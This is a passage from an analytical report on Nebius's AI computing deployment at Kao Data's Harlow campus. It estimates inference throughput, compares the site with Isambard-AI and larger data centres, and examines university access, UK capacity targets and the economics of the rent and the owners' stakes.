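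Demand from British businesses drops at night, and inference output probably falls further than power use because GPUs draw power even when serving only a few requests. Half the benchmark rate is a reasonable guess for a well-run service. For DeepSeek R1 at the two time limits, that is 18 to 35 million tokens a second, or 1.6 to 3 trillion a day.

Less typical workloads could take the output well outside that range. It could fall to about 1.5 million tokens a second, half the DeepSeek V4 Pro figure, or approach 130 million if customers mostly used gpt-oss 120B and kept the machines 80 per cent busy.

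These totals assume that every GPU is doing inference, so every hall that Nebius rents out for training reduces the token count in proportion. Better software will increase it. Nvidia reports that software improvements alone raised some MLPerf results by up to 1.6 times between the two 2026 rounds.

### Isambard-AI and the largest sites

Harlow's raw speed can be compared with another system's only at the same numerical precision, because chips calculate faster with shorter numbers. SemiAnalysis lists a Blackwell Ultra GPU at 15,000 trillion operations a second with 4-bit numbers, 5,000 trillion with 8-bit and 2,500 trillion with 16-bit. These are "dense" speeds, which exclude sparsity, a shortcut that skips some calculations and can double the advertised figure.

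Isambard-AI in Bristol, the UK's best-known public AI supercomputer, has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips and uses about 5 MW. Each chip contains one GPU from the older Hopper generation, which can perform 1,979 trillion dense 8-bit operations a second. The whole machine reaches about 10.8 exaflops, or 10.8 billion billion operations a second. The usually quoted figure of 21 exaflops is its speed with sparsity.

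At the same precision, 10,000 Blackwell Ultra GPUs would reach 50 exaflops, four to five times Isambard-AI's speed, while using a little over four times the power. Most of Blackwell Ultra's advantage is in 4-bit arithmetic, which Hopper GPUs can't do natively. For a model that works well with 4-bit numbers, Harlow's raw speed would be about 14 times Isambard-AI's. Scientific simulations that need 64-bit numbers would probably run faster on Isambard-AI, because Nvidia cut Blackwell Ultra's 64-bit speed to a small fraction of Hopper's.

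If Harlow's GPUs sustained 40 per cent of their peak 8-bit speed, a fairly good rate for training, they would perform about 5 × 10²⁵ operations in 30 days. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Harlow could do that much in under a fortnight if Nebius gave the whole building to one customer.

Epoch AI measures the largest sites in H100-equivalents, each equal to the peak speed of one H100, Nvidia's main AI chip in 2023. By dense 8-bit speed, 10,000 Blackwell Ultra GPUs equal about 25,000 H100s. Epoch AI (2026) estimates 57,000 H100-equivalents for 50 MW of computers at Nebius's New Jersey site, which also works out to about 25,000 for 22 MW. Harlow would reach about 52,000 with 5,900 Rubin GPUs, or about 88,000 with 9,900.

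The largest AI data centres have far more power than the Harlow deployment. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, first in November, with about 1,037 MW of IT power. Amazon built the site for the AI company Anthropic, and its capacity is 47 times the 22 MW at Harlow. Colossus 2, owned by Elon Musk's xAI, has about 946 MW. Epoch AI's earlier *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* forecast that Colossus 2 would have the computing capacity of 1.4 million H100-equivalents in 2026, about 55 times the Blackwell Ultra estimate for Harlow.

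The record for computing capacity at a single site has also risen quickly. According to Epoch AI, the largest site in September 2024 was xAI's first Colossus, with 100,000 H100-equivalents, four times Harlow's capacity.

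## Who will use it, and does it serve universities?

Kao Data began its June announcement by promising that the agreement would "directly support AI innovation in the UK's leading academic and research communities". Since then, the two companies have mostly talked about business customers. No university appears to have said that it will run work at Harlow, and neither company has announced reserved capacity for researchers or academic pricing at the site.

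Nebius's statements matter more here than Kao Data's, because a colocation landlord doesn't decide who gets time on its tenant's computers. In Kao Data's release, Nebius's Andrey Korolenko said the new capacity would help "UK AI builders and enterprises". Kao Data's Spencer Lamb described an even narrower group in August, saying in Data Centre Magazine's *Nebius deal marks significant moment for Harlow campus* (2026) that Nebius would provide inference to "large enterprise customers".

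Nebius said in its announcement that researchers, businesses and public services would be able to use its new UK capacity. But it was describing all three of its new sites together, and the two British customers it named were both companies.

Kao Data's promise could still come true in a weak sense, because a university can buy computing from Nebius on the same terms as a bank. How useful this access would be depends on what the university wants to do.

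### How Token Factory works for a customer

A customer starts by choosing an open model. Large models usually answer hard questions better, while small ones are cheaper and faster. Nebius has already loaded the models, so the customer's programmers can switch between them by changing a line or two of code.

The customer then chooses between shared and dedicated capacity. With shared capacity, many customers share one copy of a model and pay for the tokens they use, but responses may slow down when demand is high. With dedicated capacity, Nebius reserves GPUs for one customer and charges for the time reserved, even if the customer sends no requests. The speed is more predictable, and the customer can run its own adapted version of a model.

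Suppose a historian wants a model to sort 100,000 digitised letters by subject. If each letter is 2,000 tokens long and each answer takes 200, the job uses 220 million tokens. Providers usually charge more for tokens the model writes than for those it reads, but at an assumed flat price of £2 per million, the job would cost £440, which a small research budget could cover.

Dedicated capacity suits heavier, steadier use. Eight GPUs at an assumed £3 an hour each would cost £576 a day, enough to buy 288 million tokens on the shared service. A university help desk that used 20 million tokens a day would pay £40 a day for the shared service, so it would have little reason to reserve GPUs.

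Token Factory is less useful to researchers who study AI itself. It returns a model's answers, but studying a model's inner workings or training a new one from scratch requires control of the machines. Nebius rents those through AI Cloud, so how much of this research Harlow can support depends on how much of the building Nebius gives to AI Cloud.

### Revolut and Prima Mente

Revolut, a financial technology company founded in London, has more than 75 million customers. According to Nebius, it uses Token Factory to run both AI agents that try to stop financial crime as it happens and a chat system that handles more than a million support tickets a month.

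A million tickets a month would use little of Harlow's capacity. Even at a generous 20,000 generated tokens each, they would average about 7,700 tokens a second, less than 0.05 per cent of the 18 to 35 million a second that the whole building might generate with a model like DeepSeek R1. The crime agents may use far more, but Nebius would still need a great many customers like Revolut to fill 22 MW with inference.

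Prima Mente is closer to academic research. It trains models on biological data to look for treatments for brain diseases such as Alzheimer's and Parkinson's, and it has support from the UK's Sovereign AI Fund, a government-backed investor in AI start-ups. It was already a customer when Nebius opened its first UK site in November 2025. At the time, Prima Mente's founder, Ravi Solanki, said in insideHPC's *Nebius AI Cloud Deployed in UK with NVIDIA AI* (2025) that Nebius let his team run "dozens of experiments simultaneously". In June 2026 he said that the UK expansion would allow more experiments.

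Neither company is a confirmed user of Harlow. Both were using Nebius before KLON-03 was ready, and Nebius hasn't said which data centres they use. Nebius could serve them from its existing site near London, from any of the three new UK sites or, where their data rules allow, from abroad.

### How British academics get AI computing now

Researchers in the UK can apply for free time on the AI Research Resource (AIRR), a group of publicly funded supercomputers. It began with two machines, Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol and Dawn at the University of Cambridge. Dawn has 1,024 Intel GPUs, according to *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*, a government guide. Cambridge has since added Zenith, and the government's current page, *AI Research Resource*, lists Zenith and Isambard-AI as the two machines users can access.

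Applicants ask for GPU hours, where one GPU hour is one chip running for one hour. The main routes in 2026 differ in who can apply and how much they can get:

| Route | Who can apply | GPU hours per project | Time to use them | Equivalent in GPUs running nonstop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | UK researchers in universities, industry and other organisations | Up to 10,000 | 3 months | About 5 |
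| Rapid Access | UK micro, small and medium-sized businesses | Up to 20,000 | 3 months | About 9 |
| AI Open Access | Anyone whose project fits the government's AI for Science priorities | 50,000 to 1.4 million | 6 or 12 months | About 6 to 320 |

The Gateway route is for newcomers and for testing code before a larger application. An award provides computing time but no money for staff or anything else, according to *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers* by UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's main public research funder. Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* lists medical research, nuclear fusion, materials and quantum technologies among the priorities for AI Open Access. A historian or political scientist would find it harder to qualify.

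The government set aside up to 8 million GPU hours on Isambard-AI for AI Open Access, according to the *AI open access call*. That is about a sixth of what the machine could supply in a year if every GPU ran continuously, and enough for 160 of the smallest projects or five of the largest. The organisers impose quotas during each project, so a team can't leave its whole allowance to the final month.

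Harlow's estimated 10,000 GPUs would supply 8 million GPU hours in 33 days. Each is about two and a half times as fast as one of Isambard-AI's at 8-bit precision, so they could do the work of 8 million Isambard-AI GPU hours in about two weeks. Reserving even 5 per cent of Harlow for universities would therefore make a noticeable difference, but nobody has promised to do so.

At the assumed £3 a GPU hour, the GPU hours in a full Gateway award would cost £30,000 from a commercial provider, and those in the largest AI Open Access award would cost £4.2 million. A newer GPU would need fewer hours for the same work, but few academic groups could pay anything near £4.2 million from an ordinary grant.

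### Is there enough public computing?

AIRR had enough capacity in its first months, but by late 2026 there were signs that it was running short. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) describes an evaluation that the consultancy London Economics did for the government. It found that universities were the heaviest users, with 414 projects from 43 institutions, and that the machines had met demand over the period it studied. But London Economics also warned that demand was beginning to "appear constrained by system capacity", particularly as the Sovereign AI Fund gave start-ups time on the same machines.

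The operators in Bristol saw similar pressure. Isambard-AI supported about 1,000 projects and more than 4,000 users in its first year, according to the University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer*. Simon McIntosh-Smith, who directs the centre that runs it, said that use had exceeded the centre's expectations. The evaluation supports his claim, though he had an obvious interest in making it.

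Estimates of total national demand are much less reliable. In another government report that Salmon covers, the consultancy Technopolis estimates demand at 33 to 40 billion Nvidia H100 GPU hours a year and expects it to reach 1.1 trillion by 2031. Even 33 billion hours would take about 3.8 million H100s running all year, some 150 times Harlow's estimated capacity. Technopolis also estimates that national facilities meet about 15 per cent of current demand. Supplying that share would take more than half a million H100s, but Isambard-AI, the largest of those facilities for AI, has 5,448 GPUs of comparable speed. The demand estimate and the 15 per cent estimate therefore can't both be based on GPU hours in the ordinary sense.

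In Technopolis's survey, national facilities account for just under a third of academics' computing use, so most of it happens elsewhere, including on universities' own clusters. Industry relies much more on commercial cloud. The survey probably overstates the role of national facilities because of how Technopolis invited people to respond. Technopolis also looked at five years of publications and found that research referring to AI grew fastest in the arts and humanities, by more than 200 per cent. Many of those researchers would have computing jobs more like the historian's letters than like training a large model, and a token service would suit them well.

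The government is adding public capacity, though the largest addition is years away. In its *Expression of Interest* (2026), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology sought a host for a £750 million AI supercomputer designed partly for large-scale inference and AI agents. The first phase should open in early 2028 with up to 10 MW. The full machine should follow in the 2029/30 financial year and would draw 20 to 30 MW, about as much as Nebius's computers at Harlow. A research organisation has to lead any bid, so Kao Data could take part only as a partner.

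### How Harlow could reach universities

The simplest route is for academics to pay. Researchers can usually include commercial cloud computing in a grant budget, and could spend that money with Nebius. This works best for small or urgent jobs and for work that doesn't fit AIRR's rules. For anything large, a free AIRR award is much more attractive if they can get one.

Nebius also gives some computing away. Its research grants consist of cloud credits and Token Factory tokens, in amounts that Nebius decides for each proposal. Postgraduate students, postdoctoral researchers and academic staff can apply, as can people leading computational projects at non-profit research organisations. Nebius expected to decide on applications for 2026–27 by early in the fourth quarter of 2026. The grants are the nearest thing to an academic price, but they aren't specific to Britain. Named recipients include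 teams from Stanford and Utrecht. Nebius hasn't published a total budget or promised that British winners' work will run in Harlow.

A third recipient is the "London Institute", presumably the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences, an independent research centre. Nebius listed the institute among its British customers when it opened its first UK site in 2025. So Nebius has at least one research user in Britain, though the relationship predates the Harlow deal and the institute may be getting some or all of its computing free.

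A government contract could bring in far more academics. DSIT has been planning an AIRR Cloud service, run by one company that would buy computing from several cloud providers. DSIT's *AIRR Expansion AI Cloud Compute* (2025) describes the intended users as researchers, small firms and public bodies. A notice on Find a Tender, the government's procurement site, values the contract at up to £250 million over a maximum of four years.

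Nebius could become one of the providers. Spread evenly, £250 million is £62.5 million a year, which would buy about 21 million GPU hours at £3 each. That is about 2,400 GPUs running all year, or nearly a quarter of Harlow's estimated total, before the cost of storage and support. But in July 2026 DSIT still said it was going to introduce AIRR Cloud, and the government doesn't appear to have announced a supplier since. Even if Nebius joined, the manager might send work to Nebius's other sites or to its competitors.

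The government tried the idea that summer, but only with businesses. Its *Cloud access call* (2026) offered small and medium-sized firms up to £400,000 each of commercial cloud computing, for around 20 projects. Applications were open for one week in July. Firms could name a preferred provider, but the government planned to give details of the available providers only to the winners, so there is no public sign of whether Nebius was one of those providers.

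Universities might gain indirectly if start-ups moved their work to commercial cloud, since that would leave more time on Isambard-AI and Zenith. The £500 million Sovereign AI Fund, launched in April according to UKTN's *The UK’s AI future depends on more than compute* (2026), could have this effect. It invests in companies and gives them computing time, and some of them, including Prima Mente, already use Nebius. But the effect would be small unless the fund's companies used commercial providers instead of AIRR. At the moment they seem to use both, and London Economics identified the fund as a source of pressure on the public machines.

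Nebius Academy, the company's education and research arm, ran a 14-week course on using AI in mathematics at the London Institute from February 2026, according to the institute's *Learn AI for maths*. Nebius said in its June announcement that the academy was building partnerships with universities, but it named none in Britain. In the United States, Rowan University (2026) in New Jersey announced a joint programme with Nebius to develop courses in AI and cloud computing. Such courses can help researchers use computing well, but they don't entitle them to use any GPUs.

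### Research computing already on the campus

The Harlow campus has a better record of serving researchers than the Nebius deal alone suggests. Its main research machine was Cambridge-1, which Nvidia launched there in July 2021 as the UK's most powerful supercomputer. Contractors installed it in 20 weeks during the pandemic, according to Kao Data's *Launch of NVIDIA Cambridge-1* (2021). ITPro's *Nvidia to build ‘UK’s most powerful supercomputer’* reported that Nvidia planned to use 80 of its DGX A100 systems. Each has eight GPUs, for a total of 640.

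Cambridge-1 was the first machine of its kind that Nvidia built for outside research teams, according to Computer Weekly's *The Cambridge-1 switch-on*. Nvidia named the founding partners from the start: King's College London, the Guy's and St Thomas' hospital trust, the drug companies AstraZeneca and GSK, and Oxford Nanopore, which makes equipment for reading DNA. Oxford Nanopore planned to use the machine to improve the software that analyses genetic data. The only named user of KLON-03 is Nebius itself.

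Researchers may also be able to move data to and from the campus quickly. Data Centre Review's *Kao Data expands Harlow Campus with second 10MW data centre* lists Janet, the high-speed network that connects British universities, among the networks available in KLON-02. Kao Data could probably extend the connection to KLON-03 through its own cables, although it hasn't said it will. The link would make almost no difference to the historian, whose letters would fit on a memory stick, but it would be valuable for a project with a lot of data. Sending 100 terabytes of medical scans takes about 22 hours at 10 gigabits a second, compared with more than nine days at one gigabit.

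It's unclear whether anyone still does research on Cambridge-1. Hogan explained in *NVIDIA Cambridge-1 AI Supercomputer Expands Reach to Researchers via the Cloud* that, after the launch, Nvidia connected it to DGX Cloud, its rental service, so that more researchers could use it. Neither Nvidia nor Kao Data appears to have given a public update on the machine in 2026. Its chips are now more than five years old, which is longer than Nebius expects its own hardware to last, so Nvidia may well have retired or replaced them. In its June release, Kao Data still described the campus as the country's biggest concentration of computing for AI, university research and the life sciences. It didn't explain how it had measured that, and for academic AI research alone the claim is hard to reconcile with Isambard-AI, which has more than eight times as many GPUs as Nvidia planned for Cambridge-1.

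## How much does Harlow add to the UK's AI computing capacity?

Harlow's 22 MW is a little over one per cent of the capacity of all UK data centres in mid-2026. It is less than 0.4 per cent of the 6,000 MW that the government thinks the country will need for AI by 2030. Harlow would be a much larger share of the data centre space that holds AI chips, perhaps 5 to 12 per cent. That range is a guess, because the government doesn't appear to have published a count of such space.

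### Nebius's UK sites

On 8 June 2026 Nebius said it was investing about £1.7 billion in three new UK deployments. It already had one, opened in November 2025 in a building owned by Ark Data Centres at Longcross Park in Chertsey, Surrey.

Longcross is the best documented of the sites. BeBeez's *Ark DC to add new building to Longcross data center campus* (2026), another repost from Data Center Dynamics, gives the original plan as 16 MW for 7,000 Blackwell Ultra GPUs, with 4,000 of them in the first phase. That is about 2.3 kW per GPU, close to the 2.2 kW used in the estimate of 10,000 GPUs at Harlow. But Longcross cools its servers with air, so its racks hold fewer GPUs. The first 4,000 would average 32 per rack across the planned 126 racks, while a liquid-cooled rack at Harlow could hold 72.

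By June 2026 Nebius had reserved the whole building. Ark had 16 MW running there and was delivering another 3 MW, as Mitchell reported in *Nebius fills Ark's Longcross data centre to capacity* (2026). Ark also has planning permission for a separate 36 MW building on the campus, but Nebius has agreed to lease only the existing one, so counting the 36 MW as part of its programme would be premature.

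The next site to become public was Newport in South Wales. On 13 August, Vantage Data Centers (2026) announced that Nebius would lease space on its campus there for training, inference and AI agents. Neither company gave the size. The campus has operated since 2010, and ServerNews reported that Microsoft's cloud business is one of its largest tenants.

It's unclear whether a third new site exists. Structure Research's *Nebius to deploy with Vantage in South Wales AI Growth Zone* calls Newport the third UK location Nebius has disclosed, after Longcross and Harlow. Data Center Dynamics counted the extra space at Longcross as one of the three new deployments, and if that's right, all three are now public. But Vantage said in August that the £1.7 billion covered four UK sites. Either Nebius has one more location to announce, or it counts its original Longcross space and the expansion as two sites.

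### What the 65 MW covers

Nebius mentioned its 2025 deployment and the three new ones in consecutive sentences, then added, "Combined, the deployments will reach 65 MW when fully ramped up in 2027." The 65 MW could cover all four deployments or only the three new ones. The Energy Mag's *Nebius to Invest £1.7 Billion in UK AI Compute Expansion* (2026) applied it to all four, while ITPro's *Nvidia touts its contribution to UK sovereign AI plans* and Data Center Dynamics applied it to the new three.

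Depending on the reading, Newport could be a fairly modest deployment or nearly twice the size of Harlow:

| What the 65 MW covers | Longcross's part of the 65 MW | Harlow | Left for Newport and any unnamed site | Nebius's UK total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four deployments | 19 MW | 22 MW | 24 MW | 65 MW |
| Three new ones, including the last 3 MW at Longcross | 3 MW | 22 MW | 40 MW | 81 MW |
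| Three new ones, none of them at Longcross | None | 22 MW | 43 MW | 84 MW |

Vantage's statement slightly favours the first row. Nebius presumably approved the text, which groups four sites under the £1.7 billion, and Nebius may have grouped the megawatts the same way. But Vantage was describing money, and Nebius doesn't appear to have clarified the power figure since. Its UK total is therefore between 65 and 84 MW, of which Harlow makes up 26 to 34 per cent.

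The 2027 date looks achievable. The delays Nebius reported in November pushed some of its leased capacity into the first half of 2027, which would still leave time to reach full power that year. Newport is harder to judge because Vantage gave no opening date.

### Where the 6 GW target comes from

The UK government published its AI Opportunities Action Plan in January 2025, with 50 recommendations on computing, data, skills and the use of AI. In July it published a plan for computing alone, the *UK Compute Roadmap*, which commits up to £2 billion by 2030 to public computing, such as the supercomputers that academics use. Private companies are to build most of the rest.

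The roadmap also contains the 6 GW figure, which RCR Wireless News' *UK sets 6 GW target for AI-capable DC capacity by 2030* describes as a threefold increase on existing capacity. Although most coverage calls it a target, ministers have generally presented it as an estimate of what the country will need, and nobody has promised to build it. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said the government "forecast" a need for at least 6 GW. HM Treasury's *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026), published with the October Budget, repeats the number as the capacity the UK needs to protect its national interest.

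Projections by the consultancy McKinsey in the UK government's *Compute evidence annex* show British demand for AI computing rising from 1.8 GW in 2024 to as much as 13.6 GW in 2035 in a high-demand scenario, with a possible shortfall of 5 GW by 2030. Forecasts of AI demand ten years ahead are very uncertain. In some scenarios, inference for generative AI makes up 62 per cent of demand by 2035. Nebius and Kao Data have mostly talked about using Harlow for this work, so the deployment at least matches the kind of demand the government expects.

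It's also hard to tell how much of the 6 GW the UK already has. A threefold increase to 6 GW implies that the UK had about 2 GW of "AI-capable" capacity in 2025. Yet Building's *Cost model* puts all UK data centres at 1.8 GW in mid-2026, including the many that store files or run bank websites. The government must have counted almost every data centre as AI-capable, or measured capacity differently from the industry. McKinsey's figure of 1.8 GW for AI demand in 2024 is just as odd, since meeting it would have taken the entire industry's capacity.

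The looser definition makes the target much easier to reach. An operator could put some AI servers in an older building like KLON-02 by leaving most of the floor empty, but the building would need extensive work to hold what Nebius is installing next door.

### Progress by late 2026

CMS's *UK AI Opportunities Action Plan 2026 progress report* (2026), a law firm's summary of the official review, reports that the government met 38 of the Action Plan's 50 commitments within a year. Many of those have nothing to do with data centres, so the count shows very little about how many gigawatts of computing capacity the UK has added.

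The UK is adding capacity much more slowly than it needs to. *Building* estimates that the country had about 1 GW in 2016, so it added roughly 0.8 GW in ten years. Going from 1.8 to 6 GW by the end of 2030 means adding 4.2 GW in about four years, about 13 times the past rate. That would take about 190 deployments the size of Harlow, or nearly one a week.

Forecasts differ on how close the UK will get to 6 GW. Computer Weekly's *Data dive* estimated in spring 2026, based on the planning status of known projects, that total capacity was on course for 4.9 GW by 2030. That would fall short even if every data centre in the country counted as AI-capable. Building cites a government-commissioned analysis from May that found capacity could grow by 3.3 to 6.3 GW by 2030. That would bring today's 1.8 GW to between 5.1 and 8.1 GW, so only the upper part of the range would reach 6 GW.

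In September, the consultancy Barbour ABI counted 173 proposed UK data centre projects totalling more than 14 GW, according to ServerNews' *173 проекта на 14 ГВт* (2026). If developers completed less than a third of that capacity by 2030, the UK would have the extra 4.2 GW. The average project on the list is about 81 MW, nearly four times the size of the Harlow deployment.

### Harlow's share

| Compared with | Total | Harlow's 22 MW as a share |
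|---|---|---|
| All UK data centres, spring 2026 (Computer Weekly) | 1.6 GW | 1.4% |
| All UK data centres, mid-2026 (Building) | 1.8 GW | 1.2% |
| All UK data centres in 2030, as forecast by Computer Weekly | 4.9 GW | 0.45% |
| Government estimate of AI capacity needed by 2030 | 6 GW | 0.37% |
| UK projects on Barbour ABI's list, September 2026 | 14 GW | 0.16% |

These shares assume that the totals measure IT load, as Harlow's 22 MW probably does. If the 6 GW includes cooling, Harlow should count as up to 28.8 MW, which is still under half a per cent of that total.

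Any estimate of what Harlow adds to the UK's working AI capacity depends on how much of the 1.8 GW is assumed to serve AI. If a quarter of it does, the total is 450 MW and Harlow would add about 5 per cent; if a tenth does, the total is 180 MW and Harlow would add about 12 per cent. The lower total seems more plausible because the sites with published figures are small. Isambard-AI uses about 5 MW and Nebius's first site runs at 16 MW. But Microsoft, Google and Amazon also run AI chips in their British data centres and don't disclose how many.

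Kao Data calls the project "one of the UK's largest AI cloud deployments", which is fair for now. Harlow will be bigger than Longcross when it is full, and few British AI sites of that size are known to be running. The claim may not hold for long if even a handful of the larger projects open.

Only 4.4 MW of the deal's 22 MW was new to the country's planned capacity, because a careful forecast would already have included KLON-03 at its original 17.6 MW. The deal has a larger effect on what goes inside the building. Nebius is filling it with AI hardware straight away, whereas another tenant might have installed a mixture of ordinary servers and GPUs, or Kao Data might have had to wait for a tenant.

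### What the government contributed

Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, welcomed Nebius's investment in June, saying that it "brings significant AI compute into the UK". He also supplied quotes for Ark's announcement about Longcross and Vantage's about Newport. The government seems to have contributed little else specific to Harlow. Nebius mentioned no grant, loan, tax relief or promise of government business, saying only that its plans aligned with the Action Plan.

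General government policy may have helped a little. In late 2024 the government designated data centres as critical national infrastructure. It also backs some of Nebius's British customers through the Sovereign AI Fund. The Treasury's Covenant offers extra help to "strategic" data centres that meet tests on energy, local investment and the environment. But it came more than four months after the Harlow announcement, and Kao Data doesn't appear to have applied for that status.

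Harlow doesn't appear to be in an AI Growth Zone either. The government designates these zones to give AI data centres faster planning and power connections, and they include parts of the North East, South Wales and Lanarkshire. Under the roadmap, each zone is expected to offer at least 500 MW, with one passing 1 GW by 2030. Kao Data's three Harlow buildings will total about 42 MW. Vantage advertised Newport's place in a zone in the headline of its release, and Kao Data would probably have done the same if Harlow were in one.

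Harlow needed the help less anyway, because the campus already had power and permissions. The Newport campus is inside the South Wales zone, but it had been running for well over a decade before the government created any zones. The South Wales zone runs along the M4 motorway from Newport to Bridgend and should have more than 1 GW in operation by the early 2030s. Much of that capacity comes from projects that were already under way, according to the trade site TeleInfoToday. Nebius's lease is the first commercial commitment announced there, which is progress for the zone, though Nebius might well have chosen Newport even without the zone.

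Critics argue that the same is true elsewhere. Ministers had said that the North East zone could attract up to £20 billion. *Zoned by the Applicants* (EuropeanPowell, 2026) reports that the campaign group Spotlight on Corruption learned through a freedom of information request that this was an estimate of the investment needed to use the site's electricity supply, and that no company had committed the money. Ten large data centres in the region already had planning permission six months before the government announced the zone. EuropeanPowell, a blogger who advised on the group's report, is a committed critic of the programme, but the account of the £20 billion relies on the government's own reply.

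Some zones have since attracted firmer commitments. In August 2026 the Cabinet Office's *Lanarkshire AI Growth Zone secures £300 million investment* (2026) announced new investment in the Scottish zone and a Scottish base for the computer maker Dell. It's too early to know how much computing capacity will result.

### Announced, contracted and operating

Companies and ministers often add together capacity at different stages of development. Announced capacity is what a developer says it intends to build. It may not yet have a tenant, planning permission or a grid connection. Contracted capacity has a signed agreement, such as a customer's lease or a deal to buy power. Operating capacity has electricity, cooling and working computers that customers can use.

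The gaps between these stages are large. In November, Nebius reported contracts for 4 GW of power worldwide and hoped to reach 5 GW by the end of the year, according to ServerNews' *+571 % к выручке за год* (2026). Earlier in 2026 it was running a little over 200 MW, about a twentieth of the contracted 4 GW. Ark has announced £807 million of spending at Longcross but had committed only £335 million of it by June, Tarre reported in *Ark to invest GBP £807m in Surrey data centre expansion* (2026).

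Harlow is contracted and was partly equipped by August. That puts it ahead of some much larger British projects:

| Project | Size | Announced | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nebius at Longcross, Surrey | 19 MW | June 2025 | 16 MW running by June 2026 |
| Nebius at Harlow, Essex | 22 MW | June 2026 | Hardware going in by August; no public confirmation that customers can use it |
| Nebius at Newport, South Wales | Undisclosed | August 2026 | Lease signed |
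| Ark's second building at Longcross | 36 MW | June 2026 | Planning permission granted; no tenant named |
| Nscale and Microsoft at Loughton, Essex | 50 MW at first | September 2025 | Facing years of delay |

The Loughton project shows that a contract doesn't guarantee computing capacity. Nscale, a British AI cloud company, had a chip supplier and Microsoft as its customer, and planned about 23,000 Blackwell Ultra GPUs, more than twice the estimate for Harlow. Both companies presented the project as the UK's largest AI supercomputer. By October 2026 it faced years of delay because Nscale couldn't get enough power from the grid, as Cawley reported in *Nvidia-backed Neocloud Nscale faces years of delay* (2026). Kao Data had a working substation at Harlow years before it signed Nebius, and this may be the most valuable thing it had to offer.

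Nscale is taking an approach closer to Nebius's in a separate project with BT, the telecoms company. ITPro reports that they are building AI data centres at three existing BT sites. The power supply at each site limits how much computing it can hold, so the UK probably can't reach 6 GW this way.

Comparing projects by investment is even less reliable. *Data centres at the intersection of sovereignty and innovation*, an overview by the law firm Macfarlanes, lists £22 billion from Microsoft, £5 billion from Google and £1.5 billion from CoreWeave, an American competitor of Nebius. Nebius's £1.7 billion is slightly more than CoreWeave's figure and a small fraction of Microsoft's. But the companies may be counting different things, such as chips, buildings, staff and running costs, over different periods, so the totals don't show which company is adding the most computing capacity.

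Alexander (2026) mapped the UK industry in *Inside the reality of Britain's data centre boom* and found that much of its existing capacity was unused. Some unused capacity is normal, because tenants reserve more power than they draw and landlords keep space free for them to grow. Some may be in older halls that can't cool AI racks, which would explain why AI capacity is short while other space is unused. Nebius has reserved 22 MW at Harlow whether or not it finds enough customers, so a national count would probably include the full amount even if half the racks were empty.

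## Who pays, and who carries the risk over ten years?

Kao Data and its owners are paying for the building at Harlow, while Nebius is buying the computers and will pay rent for ten years. Neither company has published its costs. Rough estimates suggest that Nebius has several times as much money at stake and would lose money first if demand for AI computing fell. Kao Data's main risk is that it depends heavily on a single tenant.

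All the amounts in this table are illustrative:

| Cost | Who pays | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Building, power and cooling equipment | Kao Data | £170–220 million |
| First set of computers | Nebius | £575 million, or up to £810 million |
| Ten years of rent, excluding electricity | Nebius, to Kao Data | £320–365 million |
| Replacement computers after about five years | Nebius, if it buys them | Possibly as much as the first set |

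### Who owns Kao Data

Infratil first invested in Kao Data in August 2021, putting in about £120 million, according to Legal & General, the British insurer that is also an investor. Infratil raised its stake from 40 to 53 per cent between April and September 2023, the NZ Herald reported. After that deal, Legal & General's investment arm held 32 per cent and Goldacre NOÉ Group, the founding investor, held 15 per cent, according to digiworld.news' *Infratil and L&G Capital increase investment in Kao Data*. By March 2026 Infratil's share had reached 54.7 per cent.

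Infratil had by then invested NZ$574 million in Kao Data and taken no cash out. Independent valuers put its stake at NZ$865 million, or about £378 million at the exchange rate Infratil uses for its forecasts. That implies all of Kao Data's shares are worth about £690 million. Infratil calculates its return so far at 15.4 per cent a year, but the gain is unrealised and depends on the valuers' view of future rents, including those from Nebius.

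The March valuation probably already included the Nebius contract. Infratil's annual report lists the 22 MW agreement among the events of the year to 31 March 2026, and its results presentation describes KLON-03 as contracted by that date. Nebius and Kao Data must therefore have reached the agreement more than two months before they announced it.

A failure at Harlow would hurt Kao Data badly but Infratil only slightly, because Kao Data makes up only about 4 per cent of Infratil's assets. Data centres account for just over half of those assets, according to Infratil's *Data centre demand drives growth and guidance increase*, a statement from its September 2026 investor day, but most of that is CDC, a much larger Australian operator.

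### What Kao Data is spending

Kao Data's capital spending rose from £73 million to £202 million in the year to March 2026. Its net debt rose by £142 million to £252 million over the same year, so it borrowed about 70 per cent of what it spent, and its owners supplied much of the rest. Infratil expects Kao Data to spend another £175–195 million in the following year. The spending covers several projects, including the new site at Park Royal.

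Infratil hasn't given a separate cost for KLON-03, but it says CDC's construction costs average in the "mid-teens" of millions of Australian dollars per megawatt, excluding land. At A$15 million (about £7.8 million) per megawatt, 22 MW would cost £172 million. London is an expensive place to build, so £10 million per megawatt, or £220 million in total, is also plausible, although Kao Data already had the land and a substation at Harlow.

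Kao Data's earnings are still small compared with its debts. In the year to March 2026 it had revenue of £48 million, of which £4.7 million was left after running costs but before interest, tax and depreciation. If it borrows at about 6 per cent, as CDC does, its interest bill would be around £15 million a year. This is common for a developer whose newest buildings aren't earning anything yet, and Infratil says comparing debt with earnings isn't appropriate for Kao Data at this stage. Kao Data has also fixed the interest rate on nearly all its debt, but it still needs its new buildings to open and its tenants to pay.

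Infratil's August *Investor newsletter* (2026) says KLON-03 will be operational from early 2027, slightly later than the date in the permit application, so Kao Data will probably collect little rent from Nebius before its next financial year begins in April 2027. If the ten years start when the building opens, they will end in early 2037.

### Estimating the rent

Kao Data's own revenue gives a rough price for its space. The £48 million excludes electricity, which the company charges to its tenants separately. Its operating capacity grew from 29 to 37 MW during the year, an average of 33 MW:

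£48 million ÷ 33 MW = £1.45 million per megawatt a year

£1.45 million × 22 MW = £32 million a year

The previous year's accounts give almost exactly the same price, and CDC's figures suggest a similar one. CDC expects its 1.1 gigawatts of contracts to earn A$2.2 billion a year after running costs, or A$2 million a megawatt. It currently keeps 74 per cent of its revenue after those costs, so it would be charging rent of about A$2.7 million (£1.4 million) a megawatt each year.

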